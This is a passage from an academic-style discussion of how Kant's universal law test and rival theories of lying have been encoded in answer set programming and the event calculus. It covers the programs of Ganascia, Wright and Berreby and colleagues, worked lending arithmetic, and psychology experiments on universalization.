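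But there may be more than one settled state. If simulated lenders start out trusting and every borrower is honest, they lend, get repaid and go on lending. If they start out trusting nobody, they never lend, so they never discover that the borrowers are honest. In the second case the program would forbid honest borrowing. Rawls's adjusted world has no beginning, so his procedure doesn't specify which starting point the designer should use.

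The designer must also decide which agents can adapt. If borrowers give up lying when it stops working, lenders may start to trust them again, which makes lying profitable again, and the program could repeat this cycle without settling. Under Rawls's law, borrowers in need keep trying to borrow by lying whatever happens, so only the lenders can adapt, and only in ways the designer has included. For example, a simulated lender can't open a pawnshop unless the program includes pawnshops. The designer's choices therefore limit which consequences the machine can find.

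### How many liars are enough to end lending

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the number of people a maxim covers. Suppose lenders charge 10% interest, cannot tell borrowers apart, and lend only if the expected repayment covers the loan. If a share d of borrowers default and repay nothing, a loan of $100 brings back 110(1 − d) dollars on average. Lending therefore continues only if

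110(1 − d) ≥ 100, that is, d ≤ 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Some borrowers already default, and the maxim turns a share of the others into liars who never repay.

| Borrowers already defaulting | Share of the others covered by the maxim | Total defaulting | Average repayment on $100 | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 3% | $106.72 | continues |
| 2% | 10% | 11.8% | $97.02 | stops |
| 9% | 1% | about 9.9% | $99.10 | stops |

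When 2% of borrowers already default, lending stops if the maxim covers more than about 7.2% of the rest. Everyone adopts the maxim in every row, but the number of people who lie depends on the maxim's circumstances and purpose. A maxim of lying when short of money might cover 10%, while Karli's maxim about the cousin in Reykjavik would cover far less than 1%.

Several narrow maxims can also fail together even if each would pass on its own. Suppose ten groups, each containing 1% of the honest borrowers, have different maxims. For example, one group lies to borrow money for visiting cousins, and another lies to borrow money for mending roofs. Each maxim passes when the machine tests it alone, but lending stops if all ten groups act on theirs. Hooker and Kim's rule about maximal plans would merge the ten maxims if everybody's real reason is a need for money, but it would not help if the reasons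 really are different.

The last row of the table shows that the verdict also depends on how honest people already are. A maxim covering 1% passes in a society where 2% of borrowers default and fails in one where 9% do. It seems odd that Karli is freer to lie where others are more honest. Rawls's perpetuity condition might remove this oddity by excluding the actual default rate, but the designer would then need another starting figure.

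At Sesardić's 20%, a lender who gives each promise a 0.8 probability of being kept would expect to get back only $88 on a $100 loan. She would refuse the loan even though she thinks the borrower will probably repay. "Promises are usually believed" can therefore stay true after promises stop getting people loans, and a program that treats belief as enough for a loan would miss the contradiction.

Lenders could also raise interest rates. They would break even at 25% interest if 20% of borrowers defaulted, and at about 13.4% if 11.8% did. Higher rates might drive away some honest borrowers, which would raise the share of liars among those who remain. If a tenth of the honest borrowers left, the break-even rate would rise from 13.4% to about 14.9%. Whether this ends in a new equilibrium or in no lending at all depends on how many borrowers leave after each increase, and a simulation could work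 out the outcome only if somebody had measured that.

A narrow maxim passes the test only when lenders cannot tell which borrowers it covers and have to rely on averages. If the law is public and Jan also knows that Karli wants the money to visit a cousin, Jan can refuse Karli and go on lending to everyone else. The maxim covering 1% then fails just as one covering everybody does, and the 9.1% threshold no longer matters. Karli could avoid refusal only by concealing her purpose.

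### How people imagine everyone doing it

Psychologists have tested whether people without philosophical training reason similarly. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied *threshold problems*, in which an action is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

They do not think that people literally imagine everyone performing the action. That would make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. On their account, people imagine that everyone feels *free* to do it, and count only the "interested parties", who would then go ahead. Olson's universal law is limited in much the same way, because it applies only to agents who will the purpose. In their model, the probability that someone judges an action acceptable is

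P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here U(n) is the total welfare when n people act, nᵢ is the number of interested parties, τ measures how strongly differences in welfare affect the judgment, and β measures a general lean toward approving or disapproving.

In the main experiment, participants read about 20 vacationers fishing in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. One vacationer, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, all 19 would like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same harmless result in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second. The analysis covered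 608 of the 1,000 recruits because the rest failed the control questions.

The others' restraint might have suggested to participants that using the hook was against a local norm. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a version in which all the vacationers were interested but committed to traditional fishing, and varied only whether heavy use of the hook would harm the fish. When heavy use would harm the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's act, compared with 93% when it would not. A norm against the hook would have been equally strong in both cases, so it does not explain the difference.

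In another experiment relevant to the practical reading of Kant's test, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would destroy the fish if everybody used it. His profits don't depend on fish, so universal use would not defeat his purpose, and 90% of a separate group of participants agreed that he would be no less likely to achieve it. Participants nevertheless judged him much as they judged the fisherman. About 71% accepted his act when the others had no interest in the oil, and 42% when they did. They seem to have been concerned with everyone's welfare rather than with whether John's maxim undermines itself, so a machine built to match their judgments would not be running the test that Korsgaard describes.

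Only a minority of participants judged this way. When Levine and colleagues asked the same people about six numbers of interested parties, 55% accepted John's act every time and 18% rejected it every time. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly around the threshold, and the model fits their answers well. Half of the 700 recruits had failed the control questions, so these proportions describe a selected group.

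Children aged 4 to 11 heard stories such as one about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to accept this when no other child wanted a stone, but the difference was small. Of the 180 children who answered about both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the predicted direction, and 11 changed in the opposite direction. The researchers found no effect of age.

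The lying promise is not a pure threshold problem, because even one lying promise costs Jan her money, whereas one new hook harms nobody. The vignettes also stated the threshold, and fish do not react to the fishermen's intentions. Participants therefore had much less to work out than a machine that must predict how lenders would respond.

The children's study replicated the main result in a group of adults, but the replications so far come from Levine and colleagues. A later review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), relies on the same experiments. It treats universalization as a way of working out what everyone could agree to, alongside "virtual bargaining", in which people imagine the outcome of a negotiation that never takes place. Levine and colleagues had also raised the possibility that universalization is about agreement, but their studies cannot distinguish this from simply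 adding up everyone's welfare.

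## Kantian and rival rules in answer set programming

A program that applies the rule "lenders believe promises unless there is reason to doubt them" to Karli's lenders, but drops it in a world of liars, must be written in a language that allows rules to have exceptions. Answer set programming is one such language, and since 2007 researchers have used it to encode Kant's position on lying and the positions of his opponents.

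### Rules, reducts and answer sets

An answer set program is a list of rules of this form:

a ← b₁, …, bₘ, not c₁, …, not cₙ

The part before the arrow is the head and the rest is the body. The head holds if the program can derive every b and cannot derive any c. A rule without a body states a fact. A rule without a head is a constraint, which eliminates any set of conclusions that satisfies its body.

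The language has classical negation, written ¬, as well as negation as failure, written "not". A lender who follows the rule "lend ← not liar" lends to any stranger, while one who follows "lend ← ¬liar" lends only to people she can show to be honest.

With "not" in the rules, what a program can derive depends on what it cannot derive, which looks circular. The definition of an answer set deals with this by guessing and checking. We guess a set of conclusions S and use it to simplify the program:

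1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not c" for some c in S.
2. Delete every remaining "not c" from the bodies of the other rules.

The result is the *reduct* of the program. It no longer contains "not", so we can derive what follows from it directly. If the atoms we derive are exactly those in S, S is an answer set.

Wright's 2018 master's thesis, also called *Rightful Machines*, illustrates the procedure with a program of two rules:

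p ← not q  
q ← not p

We can read p as "Jan lends" and q as "Jan refuses". There are four possible guesses.

| Guess | Reduct | What follows | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | p and q, as facts | {p, q} | no |
| {p} | p, as a fact | {p} | yes |
| {q} | q, as a fact | {q} | yes |
| {p, q} | no rules | { } | no |

The program has two answer sets, one in which Jan lends and one in which she refuses, and nothing in it favors either. Other programs have no answer sets. If the only rule is p ← not p, guessing { } yields {p} and guessing {p} yields { }, so neither is an answer set.

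### Ganascia's Aristotelian program

Kant wrote his essay on the murderer at the door in reply to the French-Swiss writer Benjamin Constant, who held that "no one has a right to a truth that harms others". In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia moves the case to occupied France. A man is hiding a friend from the Gestapo, and someone who means to kill the friend asks where he is. Ganascia wrote three programs for the host, modeled on Aristotle, Kant and Constant.

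In the Aristotelian program, the host compares the available actions and chooses the least unjust. Two rules do most of the work (the names here are shorter than Ganascia's):

just(A) ← worse(D, C), not unjust(A)  
unjust(A) ← worse(C, D), not just(A)

Here C is the worst consequence of action A, and D is the worst consequence of some other action. The program includes the fact that telling the truth leads to a murder. Ganascia enters this fact by hand, whereas Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, add a model of events and causes.

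The program also needs values, so Ganascia makes a lie worse than anything else unless the program includes a statement that it is better, and does the same for murder. A lie and a murder are therefore each worse than the other. As a result, the two rules behave like p and q above for each of the host's options, and the truth and the lie can each be just or unjust. The host must answer, which eliminates the case where both options are unjust, and he cannot give two answers, which eliminates the case where both are just. The host tells the truth in half of the remaining answer sets and lies in the other half.

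If we add that a lie is better than a murder, nothing in the program supports calling the truth just, and the host lies in every answer set. But Ganascia points out that the program contains no principle to justify this preference, so someone has to add it by hand.

The journal version, Ganascia's *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), words the values differently. In the rule Wright quotes from it, a lie is worse than any other action except murder. She reports that every answer set then requires the host to tell the truth. But if murder still counts as worse than a lie, the rules above give the opposite result, because telling the truth has the worse consequence.

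### The Kantian program and its reversed rule

Ganascia's Kantian program drops "just", "unjust" and "worse". The host may adopt any maxim that passes a formal test. With shorter names, the rules in the conference paper are:

1. will(I, truth) or ¬will(I, truth)
2. will(I, lie) or ¬will(I, lie)
3. ← will(I, truth), will(I, lie)
4. will(P, S) ← will(I, S)
5. untrust(P) ← will(P, lie)
6. trust(P) ← not untrust(P)
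7. ideal_world ← not trust(P)
8. ← not ideal_world

"I" is the host, P is any person, and S is either truth or lie. The first three rules let the host adopt the maxim of telling the truth, the maxim of lying, or neither. Rule 4 universalizes his maxim by giving it to everyone. Under rules 5 and 6, people are trustworthy unless their maxim is to lie. The host acts on his maxim, and he must still give the questioner an answer.

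Ganascia explains that the last two rules require that, in an ideal society, one can trust at least one person. Rule 7 seems to do the reverse, since it derives an ideal world from somebody *not* being trusted. To see the difference, suppose there are three people: the host, Peter and Paul.

If the host adopts the maxim of telling the truth, rule 4 assigns it to Peter and Paul as well. Nobody is untrustworthy, so all three count as trusted. Rule 7 derives an ideal world only if someone is untrusted, so there is no ideal world and rule 8 eliminates truth-telling. If the host adopts the maxim of lying, all three lie and nobody is trusted. Rule 7 then derives an ideal world, so rule 8 does not eliminate lying. As printed, the program therefore prescribes lying.

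We can correct this by deleting "not" from rule 7:

7′. ideal_world ← trust(P)

| Host's maxim | People the program trusts | With rule 7 as printed | With rule 7′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | all three | eliminated | survives |
| Lie | nobody | survives | eliminated |
| Neither | all three | eliminated | eliminated, because the host gives no answer |

With rule 7′ the program has one answer set, in which the host tells the truth. Ganascia reports this verdict, and Kant defended it.

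The error is almost certainly a misprint, since Ganascia's explanation and his reported result both fit rule 7′. Larroque's (2014) lecture slides, *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones*, credit Ganascia with the rule "possible_society ← trust(P)", which is rule 7′ under another name. Larroque may have taken it from a second conference paper on his reading list, Ganascia's (2007) *Using non-monotonic logics to model machine ethics*. The passages Wright quotes from the journal version include rules 5 and 6 but no rule about an ideal world. The first conference paper prints the reversed rule twice, so anyone who copies the program from it will get the wrong verdict.

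The paper's universalization rule also needs a correction, because it uses the name "maxim_of_will" while the other rules use "maxim_will". A solver treats these as two unrelated terms, so the host's maxim would never reach Peter and Paul. Rule 4 above uses one name for both.

### The trust requirement

The corrected program needs both universalization and the trust requirement to forbid the lie. If we delete rules 7′ and 8, the host may lie or tell the truth, because a world in which everyone lies is consistent under the remaining rules, just as Karli and Jan's world of two liars was. If we keep those rules but delete rule 4, the program also permits the lie, because only the host lies and Peter and Paul are still trusted.

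The trust requirement seems more like a value than a fact. Ganascia calls the consequences of accepting a right to lie "catastrophic", since nobody could trust anyone. The program doesn't represent the host's purpose, which is to save his friend, or whether the murderer would believe him. Someone who didn't mind living without trust would have no reason to accept rule 8, so Hegel's objection applies.

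A small change brings the program closer to Korsgaard's practical reading:

7″. believed ← trust(P)  
8″. ← will(I, lie), not believed

Under rule 7″, people go on believing what they hear as long as there is someone they can trust. Rule 8″ eliminates a maxim of lying if nobody would believe the lie. The verdicts stay the same, but now the lie fails because it could not work in the universalized world, whether or not that world is bad. The designer then has to defend rule 7″, a doubtful claim about human behavior.

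Ganascia adds Peter, who lies whenever the truth could lead to a murder, to show that the program doesn't require perfect honesty. The program no longer counts Peter as trustworthy, but it still counts Paul and the host, so the ideal world still exists and the host may tell the truth. This is ordinary nonmonotonic reasoning about a fact. Peter is an exception to the default that people are trustworthy, and the prohibition on the host's lie does not change.

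Adopting Olson's strict belief rule, on which one false promise ends all belief, would amount to replacing rules 7′ and 8 in this program with the single constraint "← untrust(P)". The host's own lie would then violate the constraint even without rule 4, so universalization would make no difference. Peter's lie would violate it too, so the program would have no answer sets, not even one in which the host tells the truth.

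Rule 7′ goes to the other extreme, because it fails only when everyone lies. A town of 999 liars and one honest woman would count as an ideal world. The host also counts as one of the people he can trust, so the requirement holds if he tells the truth, even when Peter and Paul lie for reasons of their own. Singh's convention of trust has the same threshold, since belief ends only if everyone utters the falsehood.

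Ganascia suggests a stricter standard for future work, that people can trust "almost anyone". Solvers can count, so a designer could require that, say, nine people in ten can be trusted. As with lenders and defaults, somebody would have to find the right number, which would probably vary with the topic.

### Two ways for the lie to pass

In the universalization rule that Wright quotes from the journal version, other people adopt the host's maxim unless they already have a different one. This makes the universal law a default rule. If we add the fact that Paul's maxim is to tell the truth, then when the host lies, Peter lies too but Paul does not, and the program still treats Paul as trusted. Combined with rules 7′ and 8, this exception permits the host to lie because one other person is honest. In the conference version, rule 4 has no exceptions, so Paul also adopts the maxim of lying, the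 program no longer treats him as trusted, and the lie fails.

The extra condition may have been a sensible way to stop the program from giving Paul two incompatible maxims. But the universal law is the supposition under test, so it has to override the facts about Paul. A designer can allow exceptions to facts about trust and still keep the law strict.

The lie might also pass if the host could describe it more narrowly. In the Kantian program a statement has a speaker but no listener, so the host can adopt the maxim of lying but not of lying *to a murderer*. Ganascia left out the listener on purpose, because he thinks that Kant treats speaking as a public act, whereas Constant treats it as communication between two people.

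Some Kantians would reject that choice. Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, reports Korsgaard's view that the formula of universal law does not in general forbid lying to the murderer, although the formula of humanity does. Singh's program permits the lie on similar grounds. If we added a listener to Ganascia's program, we would also have to rewrite rule 5, which withdraws trust from anyone whose maxim is to lie to anybody, because people might well trust a neighbor who lies only to murderers. The program therefore agrees with Kant's essay partly because its vocabulary cannot express the maxim that Korsgaard would test.

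### Constant's program

Constant's program gives each statement a speaker and a listener. Its principles amount to three rules:

tell_truth(X) ← not undeserving(X)  
lie(X) ← undeserving(X)  
undeserving(X) ← worse(C, lie)

C is the worst consequence of telling X the truth. The murderer would use the truth to kill the friend, so he does not deserve it, and the host lies in every answer set.

Ganascia notes that this works even though the program has no premise that a lie is better than a denunciation. The value rules still make lies and murders worse than each other, as they did when the Aristotelian program's answer sets divided evenly. But the third rule checks only whether the murder is worse than the lie, not whether the lie is also worse than the murder, which is equally true in the program. If it checked both, the murderer would deserve the truth. The preference that the Aristotelian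 program needed as an extra premise is now part of the definition of deserving.

The Kantian and Constantian programs both use negation as failure. The Kantian program uses it to express a defeasible fact, that people are trustworthy unless they lie, while the Constantian program uses it to express a defeasible duty, that we owe people the truth unless they do not deserve it. A Kantian designer could adopt the first rule without accepting the second.

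The definition of an undeserving listener is also very broad. If telling a friend the truth about her cooking would hurt her, and the program counts her hurt as worse than a lie, she does not deserve the truth and the host must lie to her. Wright makes the related objection that Constant's principle removes the duty to tell the murderer the truth but might still permit the host to tell him, while Ganascia's rules require the host to lie. No answer set has the host tell the truth.

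*Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* generalizes Constant's approach. It describes a "common sense ethic" as a system of rules in which the most specific rule applies when rules conflict, so an exception for people who don't deserve the truth overrides the general duty to tell it. People reason the same way when they exempt penguins from the rule that birds fly. Wright thinks that always preferring the most specific rule works poorly in law. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. The rule about soldiers is more specific, but a court should not have to apply it to a soldier whose killings were war crimes.

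### Wright's use of answer sets for conflicts of law

Wright's programs concern legal duties rather than maxims. Laws can conflict by accident. In one of her examples, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts a stop sign in front of a base. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Wright reads this as a requirement for the legal system, since it would be false as a description of actual laws.

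Standard deontic logic assumes that obligations never conflict. If we drop that assumption and change nothing else, a single conflict makes every action obligatory, because everything follows from a contradiction. Some logicians have weakened the rules of inference to prevent this. Wright objects that these logics keep both obligations and don't help anyone decide between them. *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* uses answer sets to lay out the choices.

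Her example there, which comes from the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, is a child who has killed someone. One law says to punish killers and another says not to punish minors. Let k mean that there is a killer, m that the killer is a minor, and p that the court ought to punish. The natural way to write the laws is to make each an exception to the other:

p ← k, not m  
¬p ← m, not k

Both exceptions apply, so neither rule does, and the only answer set contains just the facts k and m. Wright therefore gives each rule a *qualification*, a marker showing that the rule does not apply in this case:

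p ← k, not q₁  
q₁ ← a, not p  
¬p ← m, not q₂  
q₂ ← a, not ¬p

Here a means that somebody acted, q₁ means that the court has qualified the rule about killers, and q₂ means that it has qualified the rule about minors. All the guesses below also include the facts k, m and a.

| Guess | Rules left in the reduct | What follows | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | all four | both p and ¬p, a contradiction | no |
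| p, q₂ | p ← k; q₂ ← a | p, q₂ | yes |
| ¬p, q₁ | ¬p ← m; q₁ ← a | ¬p, q₁ | yes |
| q₁, q₂ | q₁ ← a; q₂ ← a | q₁, q₂ | yes |
| p, q₁, q₂ | q₂ ← a | q₂ | no |

In the first answer set, the court punishes the child and qualifies the rule about minors. In the second, it spares the child and qualifies the rule about killers. In the third, it qualifies both rules and leaves the case undecided. Wright excludes the third with a constraint that requires a ruling, because Kant holds that the purpose of public law is to settle such disputes.

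Logicians distinguish *skeptical* reasoning, which accepts only what every answer set contains, from *credulous* reasoning, which adopts one of them. A skeptical machine would derive only that there is a killer who is a minor. Wright wants the law to adopt one answer set, but a court or legislature has to choose it, not the programmer, since on Kant's account private judgment has no authority to settle other people's rights.

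After choosing between the rules, the programmer writes the choice into the program. In Wright's example, a shooting in self-defense, a rule against murder conflicts with a rule permitting force against an attacker. The program first gives two answer sets, one for each way of qualifying the rules. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago in favor of self-defense, so Wright adds that strict exception to the murder rule, which leaves one answer set. She also keeps the general qualification, in case necessity or insanity later calls for another exception.

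This is a good way to handle conflicts because anyone can see which rule gave way, but someone still has to notice the right rules and facts. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Each rule is either qualified or not, so ten rules have up to 1,024 combinations. Requiring consistency eliminates many of these, but a court might still face a long list.

Answer sets have a different meaning when the defaults are about facts. In her thesis, Wright imagines a penguin named Chilly who works as an airplane pilot. Penguins don't fly and pilots do, so there are two answer sets, and more information about Chilly would show which is true. But no amount of information about the child would show which of the two laws should be set aside. A machine that used one program for both kinds of rule would need to mark which conflicts need investigation and which need a decision by someone with authority.

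### Truthfulness against philanthropy

Chapter 7 of the thesis applies the method to Kant's essay on lying. Wright argues that most readers, including Constant, have mistaken its subject. On her reading, Kant is discussing a legal duty to be truthful in official declarations, such as court testimony. Courts could not work if witnesses were allowed to lie whenever they had a kind motive, so the duty against perjury is a foundation of civil society, and ethical reasons for lying cannot override it. Kant leaves aside whether a person at his own front door may lie for ethical reasons.

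If she is right, there is hardly any conflict to program, because philanthropy is an ethical duty and the law takes priority. To show how the method would work, she supposes that there is also a legal rule of philanthropy. A witness under oath lies about where someone is, in order to prevent harm. Three rules might apply:

- r1: it is obligatory to tell the truth in testimony.
- r2: it is permissible to lie out of philanthropy.
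- r3: it is obligatory to lie out of philanthropy.

With three rules there are eight combinations of qualifications. The program eliminates the one that qualifies nothing, because the witness cannot have to tell the truth and also have to lie, and the one that qualifies everything, because it gives no ruling. Qualifying only r2 or only r3 is inconsistent for the same reason as qualifying nothing. Qualifying r1 and r2 but not r3 fails because whatever is obligatory is also permissible. Three answer sets remain:

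- The witness must tell the truth, and r2 and r3 give way.
- The witness must lie, and r1 gives way.
- The witness may lie but need not, and r1 and r3 give way.

Wright then gives the court more specific reasons to choose from. She defines perjury as untrue testimony about something material. Rules r2 and r3 can now have an exception for perjury, and r1 can have one for philanthropic lies. The program still has three answer sets, but each now includes the reason for its ruling. If the court decides that philanthropy never excuses perjury, the programmer makes the exceptions to r2 and r3 strict, and only the first answer set remains. Wright adds that Kant would probably have reached that result more directly by writing r1 without any place for a qualification.

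This program does not universalize maxims. Kant's influence is in the design, which requires laws to be consistent and lets only a public authority make the choice. The only part that resembles the universal law test is his argument that courts depend on truthful witnesses, which is a reason for making r1 strict but is not in the code. To work out that reason itself, the machine would need something like Ganascia's rules about trust, applied to courts instead of society as a whole.

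Wright calls Ganascia's attempt flawed, mainly because he mixes legal and ethical principles and then resolves the conflict "more or less arbitrarily". She also thinks he turns both Aristotle and Kant into consequentialists. Aristotle's ethics is about good judgment, and a ranking of consequences is a poor substitute for it. She finds the program for Constant more sensible, because it shows how a principled exception can change a verdict. But she sees little use in the other two programs, whose answer sets "merely reflect" the choices Ganascia made in writing them.

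That criticism seems right about the Aristotelian program, where the added preference decides the outcome, but it is a little harsh on the Kantian one. Ganascia chose the trust requirement, but it does not forbid the lie by itself. With three people, the program permits the lie until rule 4 makes it universal. The charge of consequentialism is also only half true. The program ignores the consequence that matters most to a consequentialist, the friend's death, but it does judge the universalized world by whether anyone is left to trust. Rules 7″ and 8″ would answer that part of the charge by testing only whether the lie could succeed.

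Wright's programs also depend on her choices. She limits the candidate rules to three, defines perjury, and counts a lie to prevent harm as philanthropy (a theory she describes as implausible in common law). The answer sets display the conflict among the rules she entered, but not any rule she left out.

### Sartre's prisoner in a 2025 program

A more recent program starts from Kant's prohibition. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a conference presentation by Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists fighting for Franco ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house but says that he is in Madrid, which is false, and Ramon stays safe. Under more pressure, Pablo says that Ramon is at the cemetery. He thinks this is another lie, but Ramon has moved there,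 and the Falangists kill him.

Icard and colleagues encode five ways of judging the two lies.

| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prohibition on lying | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lying permitted to people who don't deserve the truth | permitted | permitted |
| The same, but only if the lie turns out better than honesty | permitted | forbidden |
| Consequences of each statement taken separately | permitted | forbidden |
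| Total consequences of both statements | forbidden | forbidden |

The second row gives Constant's principle, and the third limits it by comparing the lie with what would have happened otherwise. If Pablo had said what he believed, the Falangists would have gone to the family's house and missed Ramon.

The presentation associates the first row with Kant, but the program contains no universalization step. It has a rule named doNotLie, and both lies break it. The program therefore starts from the verdict that Ganascia's 2007 program had to derive. Since the rule has no exceptions, the program also doesn't use the flexibility that people choose answer set programming for.

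The strict theory has a second rule, against enabling murder, which the program applies to the cemetery lie because Ramon dies. But Pablo was trying to save Ramon and didn't know he was in the cemetery. His maxim was the same both times, to mislead the Falangists in order to protect his friend, so a universal law test would have to give the two lies the same verdict.

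## Actions and their effects over time in the event calculus

Ganascia's Kantian program does not represent time. Once the host adopts the maxim of lying, everyone has it and nobody is trustworthy. Among real lenders, trust would fail in stages, as borrowers lie, loans fall due and lenders notice that nobody is paying. A machine that works through these stages has to track what has changed and what has stayed the same at each one. When universal lying ends trust, Jan still owns her house and the pawnbroker still takes watches, but logic alone does not guarantee that these facts stay true.

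### The frame problem and the inertia rule

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it. To prove that a conversation follows, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the book, and that the other person is still at home. A theory with n actions and m changeable properties may need up to n × m such statements, or a thousand for ten actions and a hundred properties. The *technical frame problem* is how to reason about actions without such statements. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes it from a philosophical frame problem, which concerns how a reasoner finds what is relevant.

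The event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, replaces these statements with one general rule. A property that can change over time, such as "Jan believes Karli", is a *fluent*. An event *initiates* a fluent if it makes it true, and *terminates* it if it makes it false. In a simple version that counts time in whole steps, three rules determine which fluents hold:

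1. holds(F, T+1) ← occurs(E, T), initiates(E, F, T)
2. holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T)
3. clipped(F, T) ← occurs(E, T), terminates(E, F, T)

Here F is a fluent, E an event and T a time, and "clipped" means that some event terminates F at T. Rule 2 is the *inertia rule*. It uses negation as failure, so a fluent that holds now will hold at the next step unless the program can derive that something ends it. The programmer therefore does not have to write, for example, that Jan keeps her house when Karli lies.

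Under the inertia rule, a fact continues to hold by default unless a listed effect ends it, so leaving out an effect can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose Jan lends out her savings and never gets them back, but the programmer forgot to list the loss as an effect. The program will conclude that she still has her savings. Without the inertia rule, the program would draw no conclusion about whether she has them.

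### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy later proposed another solution, in which a program assumes that facts persist except in abnormal cases and considers only the accounts of events that minimize abnormal cases. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a simple story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a living person. The story is now known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university.

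In the account we expect, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the person. The only abnormality is that the person does not stay alive after the shot. In a second account, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the shot does no harm. The only abnormality there is that the gun does not stay loaded. Neither account has fewer abnormalities than the other, so both are minimal and the program cannot conclude that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott found that the failure did not depend on which nonmonotonic logic they used.

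The same thing could happen to the lying promise, with a record of unpaid loans in place of the loaded gun, a quiet month in place of the wait, and a lender checking the record in place of the shot. In one minimal account the lender reads the record and stops lending, but in the other the record vanishes during the quiet month and she goes on lending. A Kantian machine that reasoned like this could not conclude that trust collapses, so it would find no contradiction and permit the lie.

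Rules 1 to 3 avoid the problem. A gun stops being loaded only if some event terminates that fluent, and the program lists no such effect for waiting. It therefore cannot derive that the gun is unloaded, and the result is that the shot kills.

### A framework with separate models for facts and ethics

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, built a system for moral reasoning on the event calculus, using answer set programming. They wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, and criticized earlier systems in which the programmer simply states that a given action is, for example, an intentional killing. Their system has four parts:

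- The *action model* contains the starting situation, the possible events with their preconditions and effects, and the inertia rule. It produces a record of what happens at each time.
- The *causal model* traces chains through this record. An event causes the fluents it initiates, and a fluent causes the events it is a precondition for.
- The *model of the good* gives events weights, based on values such as helpfulness or on rights.
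- The *model of the right* classifies each action as permissible or impermissible.

The first two models contain no ethics. A designer can replace one model and keep the rest to see how much a verdict depends on that model.

Berreby and colleagues also added two features to the event calculus that would suit Kant's test. *Automatic events* happen as soon as their preconditions hold, without anyone's decision, which is a reasonable way to represent lenders' reactions. *Simulations* are separate runs from the same starting situation, so one run could contain a single liar and another a society of liars.

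The model of the right contains five consequentialist principles and three deontological ones: a ban on killing, Kant's formula of humanity (which the paper calls the formula of the end in itself) and the doctrine of double effect. That doctrine allows an action with a foreseen bad effect if, among other conditions, the bad effect is not the means to the good one.

The rule for Kant's formula is that an action is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and is not the action's aim. This is a poor translation. In the paper's main example, leaving a patient's illness unchanged counts as an event that involves people, so the rule would forbid a harmless treatment that failed to cure one patient. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) narrows the rule, as a first approximation, to events that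 harm somebody. But both versions forbid an action only for effects the agent does not aim at. If a doctor aimed to kill a patient, neither would forbid the killing, which is the opposite of what Kant meant.

### The medical dilemma

The 2017 paper tests all eight principles on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a terrible disease and 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
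|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients Gamma cures survive only because they receive organs from the thirty it kills. Berreby and colleagues ran the program twice, first with helpfulness as the good and then with the right to life.

| Principle | What it forbids | Permitted, with helpfulness | Permitted, with the right to life |
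|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | Actions with only bad consequences | All three | All three |
| Least bad consequence | Actions whose worst consequence is worse than another action's | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | Actions that do more harm than good | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Actions with worse total consequences than another | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | Actions under a rule that does more harm than good | All three | All three |
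| Ban on killing | Actions that cause a killing | None | None |
| Kant's formula of humanity | Actions with unintended effects on people | None | None |
| Double effect | Harm as a means, or more harm than good | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

If helpfulness is the good, the doctrine of double effect rules out Alpha because it kills more people than it cures, and it rules out Gamma because the deaths supply the organs.

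Act utilitarianism selects Alpha instead of Gamma when the definition of the good changes. In this version of the right to life, any event that involves people without violating the right counts as good, even if it leaves them as ill as before. Alpha therefore scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. The treatments and the rule for act utilitarianism are the same as before, so the verdict depends on how the programmer chose to score events.

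### Whether the framework contains the universal law test

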